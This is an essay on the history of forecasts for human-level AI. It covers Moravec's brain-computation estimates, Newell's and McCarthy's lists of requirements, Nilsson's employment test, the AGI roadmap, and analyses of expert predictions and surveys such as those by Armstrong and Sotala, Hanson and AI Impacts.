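Lenat thought machines mainly lacked knowledge, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought they mainly lacked computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the requirement tenfold but hardly changed the dates.

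### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

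Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so scaling by cells instead of volume would give 1 million MIPS. In a later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, he compared weights, got a ratio of 75,000 and rounded the result back to 100 million MIPS.

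He also checked the estimate against chess. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's power to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so almost any result would have passed this check. The computing power a task needs also depends heavily on the software. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, played at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

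An error in the total has little effect on the date. Moravec thought computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate even a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. AI programs in 1998 typically ran at about 500 MIPS, so they needed 200,000 times as much computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would reach that level by about 2016 if performance doubled every year, by 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and by 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would have that much power before 2030 and the largest supercomputers within about a decade.

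In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, which has not yet ended.

### What the hardware brought

IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion calculations a second in 2005. Graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached the same speed in 2018 with low-precision arithmetic, and a $2,000 card reached it in 2025 with ordinary precision. Moravec's hardware forecast was good, although this comparison favors it because these calculations are simpler than the instructions he was counting.

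Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. Neither Blue Gene/L nor a gaming computer in 2018 could hold a conversation. Moravec expected the supercomputer's owners to use it for physics and thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, which could explain the first case. But Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, and the cheap machines of 2018 still lacked suitable programs.

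His evidence for that claim came from the field's slow years. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Once the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year, programs for reading text and recognising speech improved quickly. Moravec also noticed a change in method that foreshadowed later work. Small programs worked best when people wrote every detail by hand, but larger ones had so many settings that learning adjusted them better than programmers could.

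He also expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheaper machines, which is how companies now distribute language models, but he underestimated how much computing the training would take. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, which would take a computer with Moravec's 100 million MIPS about 12,000 years. He suggested that the factory's computer might be 1,000 times faster than the robot's, but training would still take twelve years. Running the finished model takes far less computing. Producing a word or part of a word takes roughly two operations for each of the model's 405 billion numbers, so Moravec's computer could in principle produce more than 100 of these a second. His figure is reasonable for running a program that converses well, but much too low for creating one.

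### Moravec's paradox

*Mind Children* also observes that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people inherited these abilities so well developed that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, but thought a person doing arithmetic manages less than one instruction a second. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.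 In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

This means that, for anyone listing missing ingredients, an ability's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Good relied on it as late as 1976, when he wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" ultraintelligence, as quoted in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Nilsson made the opposite point jokingly in his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, with a chart that shows AI's progress as a person's age. The chart starts with a 40-year-old medical diagnostician in 1970, reaches a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and ends with a ten-year-old child, with question marks for the date.

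The paradox has held up well for manual skills, but less well for perception and conversation. Computers became good at recognising objects and speech in the 2010s, and language models later learned to converse, a large part of social interaction, which was one of Moravec's peaks. Robots still struggle with household work that a ten-year-old can do. One likely reason is that people had already written trillions of words for the models to learn from, while nobody had recorded hand movements on anything like that scale. Moravec's explanation is therefore incomplete, because the amount of training data available for an ability has little to do with how long the ability took to evolve.

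### Newell's criteria

Moravec treated computing power as the missing ingredient. Allen Newell, co-author of the Logic Theorist, wanted a list of everything a mind has to do. He complained that psychologists were too absorbed in particular experiments to consider the mind as a whole. In 1980 and 1990 he published two overlapping lists of 13 criteria for a theory of the human mind.

In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon reduced these to twelve and graded two theories against them, with grades from "best" to "worst". Classical connectionism explains thought through networks of simple units, like the neural networks of the 1980s. ACT-R, which Anderson and Lebiere had developed themselves, combines explicit facts and rules with numbers that help determine which of them the mind uses.

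| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves flexibly, able to learn almost any task | Mixed | Better |
| Works as fast as people do | Worse | Best |
| Behaves in ways that serve its needs | Better | Better |
| Uses vast amounts of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Copes with errors and the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Combines different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
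| Uses natural language | Better | Worse |
| Has self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learns from its environment | Better | Better |
| Acquires abilities through development | Better | Worse |
| Could have arisen through evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Could run in a brain | Best | Worse |

ACT-R and connectionism each received one grade of "best", four of "better", two of "mixed", four of "worse" and one of "worst". They would therefore tie if the criteria were weighted equally, even though their grades differ on eight of the twelve. ACT-R did well on speed and coping with surprises, while connectionism did well on language, development and resemblance to the brain.

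Anderson and Lebiere admitted that they had only mixed success in making their measures objective, and commentators raised deeper objections. *Poppering the Newell test* (2003), one of the published commentaries, criticises the test for rewarding theories that cover many areas instead of penalising those that allow false predictions. A theory flexible enough to fit any result could score well while explaining little. Another commentator wanted theories to explain how thinking goes wrong as well as how it works, and doubted that the test would otherwise lead researchers to a better account of memory.

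Newell's list was for theories of human thought, so a machine doesn't have to meet every criterion. It need not have evolved, for example, or be able to run in a brain. But as a list of abilities, it has aged well. Modern language models descend from connectionist networks, yet they are strong in two areas where Anderson and Lebiere graded connectionism "worse": using vast knowledge and combining different kinds of it. Anderson and Lebiere blamed connectionism's weaknesses on its failure to recognise a level of symbols. Engineers overcame much of the weakness without adding explicit symbols, by using larger networks, more text and a design that lets the network relate distant parts of a passage. Anderson and Lebiere's explanation could still be right if the networks form something equivalent to symbols internally, which is disputed.

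Anderson and Lebiere made one change that helps with scoring. They replaced Newell's sixth criterion, "symbols and abstractions", with the ability to combine knowledge, because he had confused a mechanism with its purpose. Under Newell's wording, a scorer might fail a language model for using the wrong method even if it combined knowledge perfectly.

### McCarthy's problems

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 paper that he later revised, McCarthy made a list for machines rather than for psychologists. He argued that existing programs worked only because a person had decided beforehand what they needed to consider, whereas in ordinary life nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. His example was a physics exam question in which students have to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but a student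 could also drop the barometer and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. No programmer could list everything that an examiner might need to know to grade the replies.

McCarthy's summary names seven problems:

- common-sense knowledge of the world
- languages that can express what a person or robot is able to learn about it
- elaboration tolerance
- nonmonotonic reasoning
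- contexts that a program can reason about
- introspection
- a uniform way to reason about actions

*Nonmonotonic reasoning* means drawing conclusions that further information may overturn. In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. But people who know that a friend has a ticket and a passport conclude that she can catch her flight, without checking that she has clothes to wear, although the airline would refuse to carry her without them. If they then hear that someone has stolen all her clothes, they change their minds. A program has to make such assumptions too, because it could never finish checking every condition.

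*Elaboration tolerance* is the ability to take in a new fact without starting again. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, people have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A person who hears that only one missionary can row adds this to what she knows, but a programmer using the General Problem Solver would have to rewrite its description of the puzzle. McCarthy worked through about 25 such variations in another paper.

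McCarthy thought these problems would arise whatever method researchers chose, and repeated this in a lecture abstract, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998). He was largely right about the abilities. Language models had to handle exceptions and changing facts to be useful, and they now do so in ordinary conversation, though models from 2023 and 2024 often gave the standard solution to a puzzle after someone had changed its rules. Introspection is less settled, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what it actually did.

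The items about representation fared worse. Machines became able to discuss everyday facts and contexts without anyone first having to design a formal language for those facts or make contexts into objects that a program could name. McCarthy preferred an approach based on logic, which was not the one that worked. But in the slides transcribed as *John McCarthy*, he had conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anyone understanding how to represent the knowledge.

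### Nilsson's employment test

McCarthy's list gave no way to measure progress, but Nilsson proposed one in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an employment test, which would measure the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the 22 jobs he sampled from a list of more than 1,500. The sample ranges from paralegal and geographer to dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Nilsson's answer to colleagues who might call the test far too difficult was that people do all of those things. He added that machines only had to be able to do the jobs, since some jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

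Nilsson's fraction is better than most measures of progress because it has a published denominator, but it depends on how one counts. Geographers and retail salespeople each count as one job, although the United States has fewer than 2,000 geographers and millions of salespeople. A collection of 1,500 separate programs could also score 100%. Nilsson wanted a single general system that people could teach any of the jobs, but the fraction alone would not show whether anyone had built one.

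It also matters whether one counts jobs or tasks. If every job consists of ten tasks and a machine can do nine of them, it can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval measures performance on tasks drawn from realistic professional work. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on these tasks, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Parity on selected tasks is evidence of progress on Nilsson's test but doesn't establish a score.

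MIRI suggested giving machines the vocational exams that people take. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, warns that tests designed to compare people can mislead when a machine takes them. A nursing exam, for example, doesn't need to check whether the candidate can find the patient's bed, because human candidates can be assumed to have that ability.

Nilsson's list of jobs included proofreader, programmer and home health aide. Language models can do much of a proofreader's work and a large part of a programmer's, but no robot can replace a home health aide. The systems that came closest are general, as he had hoped, but they acquire most of their skills before they start work. He had wanted a machine with modest built-in abilities that could learn each job from a teacher. His 2008 slides listed six approaches, including neural networks, artificial evolution and programs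 that people educate like children, and he declined to say which would succeed.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) questions the goal of human-like AI and calls its attraction the "Turing Trap". His objection also shows a limit of the measure. A machine that made every worker twice as productive but could not replace any of them would score zero.

### The AGI roadmap

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a shared roadmap to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They adopted Nilsson's goal and listed 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (physical action), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skill.

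They placed several test scenarios on a map of child development, with Nilsson's test as the end goal. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's grasping to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's ideas about how children learn from other people and from tools such as books.

| Scenario | What the machine must do | What later systems achieved |
|---|---|---|
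| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games from the screen, sound and score | Learned dozens of simple games by 2015; general skill in complex new ones is less certain |
| Preschool | Do a young child's tasks with a robot or virtual body | Much of the talking and reasoning, less of the physical play |
| Reading | Pass the school reading curriculum, including picture books | Mostly achieved, without following the curriculum |
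| Stories and scenes | Turn a film into words, or a story into a film | Achieved for short pieces |
| School | Make progress in a class alongside human students | Pass many exams, but mostly on material learned beforehand |
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Parts of the task; no known pass under the full rules |

The coffee scenario comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. The robot has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but may not get physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could learn to do this in most homes with a week's practice. The undated Foresight Institute article *AI* said that no existing robot could come close, and predicted usable robots in about a decade and skilful ones a decade later. In 2025 the company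 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, which covers part of the test.

Adams and colleagues deliberately left the milestones unordered. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement had to come before language and inference, while researchers who worked with logic tended to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp and discouraged the others from collaborating. The decision was also wise because the order that deep learning researchers often assumed turned out to be partly wrong. Deep learning succeeded at perception before language, but it produced fluent language well before capable robot hands.

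They had no single measure either, because human intelligence is too varied and cognitive science could not supply a complete list of its parts. They thought their own list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient. They also worried that someone could pass a long list of tests with a separate narrow program for each task and a simple switch to choose between them. To make this harder, they recommended broad families of tasks in settings the developers had not seen.

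Even so, they suggested a rough scale. A system that did well in 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90%, or 13 of the 14 areas, its creators could say they were "almost there". The scale counts every area equally, but a calculator might make up for missing quantitative skill, while a machine without learning could not take up a new job at all. Later scores of AGI by separate abilities have the same difficulty with weighting. Adams and colleagues had also quoted a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already does.

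## Studies of past predictions and surveys of progress, 2012 to 2017

In 2012, Adams and colleagues proposed a scale for progress toward AGI but did not estimate where the field stood on it. Others began collecting evidence on such questions that year. Some looked for patterns in the dates forecasters had given for human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked experienced researchers what percentage of the distance to human-level AI their own fields had covered, and their answers could be converted into dates.

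### The dates people chose

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the institute now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. When forecasters gave a range, he used the midpoint, and when they gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. Phrases such as "during this century" could mean a range or a deadline, so he had to use his judgement.

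The dates varied widely, and two predictions were often fifty years apart. But in 34 of the 95 cases (36%), the forecaster put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. One suggested explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work look relevant but is too far off for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. The data can't show whether any forecaster thought this way. Some of the clustering may also come from the midpoint rule, since a forecaster who said "within 40 years" could be recorded as expecting AI in 20.

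By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed. The number of years they had given until AI arrived looked much like those in the other predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only predictions that gave a fairly short time could have failed by 2012. For example, a 1970 prediction that AI would take a century could not have failed yet.

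Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory about wishful thinking. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit from them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years before or after the expected death.

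AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, ran a simpler test on an edited version of the data. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between forecasters' ages and the number of years until they expected AI. The law may still hold for other technologies. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Pattie Maes of MIT first noticed the pattern in predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, though nobody kept her data. Such copying could save a forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

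### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The analysis had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. A journalist who relied on experts would get this label, but an expert who gave an argument would not. As a result, Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

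Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the occupation of the person who made them. In his table, "AGI researchers" are those who work directly on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are everyone else in the field.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
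| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In AI Impacts' edited data, the median prediction made since 2000 for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among AI researchers, but the groups are small, with 13 and 16 people respectively. The difference is hard to interpret because AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it.

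Sotala (2016), in a post titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that the experts contradicted each other, that many of their predictions had failed, and that psychologists have found people rarely become good at a task without feedback. These are good reasons to distrust any one expert's date, but they don't show that experts do no better than anyone else, the claim that depended on the wrong column.

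AI Impacts also removed survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Half of these put human-level AI more than 30 years away. The six earliest all put it closer than that, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times, so the pioneers were probably more optimistic than later forecasters. Apart from those six, predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. This could mean that forecasters learned little over time, but most of the predictions were made within two decades of one another, so they had little time to change.

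### A sample from a small circle

Muehlhauser looked at who made the 65 predictions. Five came from the first AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with people such as Nils Nilsson, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. These three groups account for about 70% of the predictions. MIRI paid for the search and had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. A search by people who knew the machine-learning community better might have found different predictions.

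*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those made in surveys. Patterns among 65 of them, such as the tendency to place human-level AI about 20 years away, may therefore reflect the habits of one community.

People who publish a date for human-level AI are also unusual. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers gave no idea how long it would take, and he suspected that skeptics had less reason to write about it. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements, and the rest gave about the same dates.

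Muehlhauser also concluded that people often exaggerate the early hype. His examples were Simon's 1960 forecast and the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied. He agreed that the hype was real and put its peak between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect within a few decades. The study weakens the common argument that new forecasts must be too early because AI forecasts always have been, since most of the famous failures come from a few people in one period.

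### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls guessing that AI work related to probability had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years. A few colleagues with as much experience roughly agreed. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA until 1993. His guess covered the period between two papers he presented, one related to probability at the main international AI conference in 1991 and another at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2012. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short, simple videos. Judges considered 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% described something important in the video.

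He then put the question to experts in other fields whenever he met them, and kept adding answers until 2017. Each percentage is a share of the distance that remained twenty years earlier. It leaves out progress made before then, so an answer of 5% doesn't mean that the field was at 5% of human level. The table combines his notes with AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Field | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
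|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and uncertainty | Hanson and colleagues, 2012 | 5–10% | Steady |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Kautz, 2016 | Already at or past human level | – |
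| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slowing |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Early stages of human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slowing |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last two or three years |
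| Explanations people can follow | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |
| No particular field | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given |

Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable with no clashes. Computers have long been better at this than people. In 2014, Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie and Faltings but mostly answered without percentages. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still needed much more progress.

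Hanson later added a rule that people should judge a field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise an expert could pick out the parts that had gone well and call those the field. The rule also prevents critics from adding new requirements after researchers have met the old ones.

Hanson informally surveyed about 15 people he happened to meet, and his wording probably varied. But it made sense to ask them about the past. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that researchers know more about what has happened in their field than about what will happen, so their answers should be less affected by optimism about their own projects. However, converting twenty years of memories into a percentage may introduce another error.

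### From a percentage to a date

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. To get such a date, suppose that a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years. Its average speed is *f*/*t* a year, and the part still to cover is 1 − *f*. If the speed stays the same, then:

remaining time = (1 − *f*) ÷ (*f*/*t*) = *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*

For a researcher who looks back over 20 years, the formula gives these results:

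| Share covered in 20 years | Remaining time | Remaining time if the share was one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 980 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 313 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 162 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 75 years |

When an expert's answer is small, a slight error in it changes the projected date a lot. Raising an answer of 5% by one percentage point moves the date by 67 years, while raising an answer of 20% by one point moves it by only about five. Nobody can measure progress in analogical reasoning to the nearest point, so an expert who says 5% might as easily have said 4%, which would make the date 100 years later, or 10%, which would make it 200 years earlier.

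The assumption of constant speed matters at least as much. If a field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, and its pace doubled in the second decade and every decade after that, it would cover another 13% in the third decade, 27% in the fourth and the remaining 50% before the end of the fifth. It would need just under 30 more years, compared with 180 at constant speed.

Using estimates for separate fields to date human-level AI requires another assumption. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. If every field on Hanson's list had to reach human level first, human-level AI would arrive only when the slowest field did, which Husfeldt's answer implies would take almost 4,000 years.

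### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said for how many years. They then considered how far the area had to go, when they started, for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks it studied, and estimated what fraction of that distance it had covered since.

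In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses. It left out anyone who said the area had covered 100% or more of the distance, since there was none left to calculate. It then applied the formula to each remaining answer and counted the years from 2020.

| Answers used | Number | Median time from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years (2056) |
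| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years (2044) |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years (2106) |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years (2162) |
| Hanson's survey | About 15 people asked | 372 years (2392) |

Hanson's median of 372 years is exactly what a 5% answer from 2012 implies, since 380 years remained then and eight had passed by 2020. The median for the 2016 survey is about a tenth as long. Hanson suggested that this was because he had asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, and AI Impacts split the survey responses by experience to check. Experience seems to account for some of the gap, but the most experienced group has only eight people, and its median is still less than half of Hanson's.

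AI Impacts offers two explanations for the split. The first is that most progress may have been recent, so researchers who started in the 1990s would average it with slow years that newcomers never saw. This has some support, since 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. In that case, whether the newcomers' shorter estimates were better than the veterans' longer ones would depend on whether the fast pace lasted. The second explanation is that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen because they haven't yet watched a promising method stall.

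The arithmetic alone could also produce a split. If two researchers both answer 10%, one after five years in the field and the other after twenty, their answers imply 45 and 180 more years. People who choose a round percentage without much thought about their time in the field will therefore seem more pessimistic the longer they have worked.

In another part of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave when asked for one directly. This is hard to reconcile with veterans being gloomier about the future in general. It fits better with the arithmetic explanation, or with veterans remembering slow decades but not expecting the next ones to be slow.

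The two surveys also covered different fields. Everyone in the 2016 survey had published at a machine-learning conference, so it included nobody from knowledge representation or analogical reasoning. Machine learning was also the fastest-moving part of AI. People who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, while those who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44. This is odd, because one would expect the whole to take at least as long as most of its parts.

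### Language and analogy since then

Under Hanson's rule, Cardie's answer should be judged against natural language research as it stood in about 1993. Researchers were then trying to get programs to parse sentences, translate, answer questions and extract facts from text. In one series of American contests, programs read news reports about terrorist attacks in Latin America and filled in forms with the attackers, targets and weapons. Current language models can do this kind of work about as well as most people, at least in widely used languages. They still make up facts and do worse in languages with little written text, so a strict scorer might not call the field finished.

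At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% implied that language would reach human level in 2093, and Kautz's 10% implied 2196. Both dates are far too late, but the percentages could still be right if progress sped up. If Cardie was right about the past and language reached human level in 2023, the field covered 20% of the distance in twenty years and the other 80% in the next ten, at eight times the yearly speed. Kautz's remark that progress had sped up over the previous five years turned out to be more useful than his percentage.

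The program that described videos is another of these cases. Describing simple clips was a hard research problem in 2012 and is now routine for models that accept video.

Analogical reasoning is harder to judge. In the early 1990s Mitchell was working with Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-3 did as well as students, or better, on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Webb's group replied that GPT-4 could solve the new puzzles if it was allowed to write and run code.

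Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Even so, their results suggest that the further 380 years implied by Mitchell's 5% is much too long. But her field also studied how people notice an analogy that nobody has pointed out to them, and a puzzle presented as an analogy doesn't test this.

The low answers for robotics still look reasonable as descriptions of past progress, whereas answers to the same question in another field failed within a decade. Dollar's figure for grasping implied a wait of almost 2,000 years or more, which nobody should take literally, but robot hands remain much clumsier than human ones.

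### How forecasts of milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also contained forecasts that people could check sooner than those about human-level AI. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace's team asked about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant can, and at least 24 people considered each one. The respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

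The respondents' forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. A smaller group, asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, so the respondents can't have had a settled view of either.

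The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander scored the milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He found that the experts had been too optimistic about six and too pessimistic about six, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He used the median answers, whereas Grace and colleagues had fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The choice of method affects the result.

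| Milestone | Combined forecast of Grace and colleagues | Forecast Alexander used | When it happened, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |
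| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2021–22 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft | 2022 | 2020 | Not by June 2023 |

The history essay, Alexander's most striking success, was exactly on time by his figures but almost three years early by the published ones. Against the published forecasts, language and coding tasks came sooner than expected, while laundry and some video games took longer. So even if the errors balanced out overall, the experts could still have been wrong about particular kinds of task.

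His scores also stop in June 2023, when some of the longest-range forecasts were still unresolved. The respondents had expected machines to take until about 2050 to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The company ran the test itself, on problems that were already public, but the result came about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

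Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. This time, by Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the experts expected and none came later. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that these milestones meant something harder, since the survey still asked about them. But that can't explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which the experts put four to ten years away and ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed.

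Alexander suspects that people choose a sensible-sounding number of years into the future and keep giving it as time passes. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone forecast moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had kept the same number. This is a milder form of the pattern in Armstrong and Sotala's data. A forecast can therefore look accurate because the event happened to fall a popular number of years away, and the 2016 respondents may have been lucky in this way.

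Experts moved their forecasts earlier once the new systems were in public use. According to AI Impacts' list of surveys, updated until 2024, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Skilled forecasters had similar trouble. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, exchanged arguments over four months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in September 2025 that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (an exam in many subjects), and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages).

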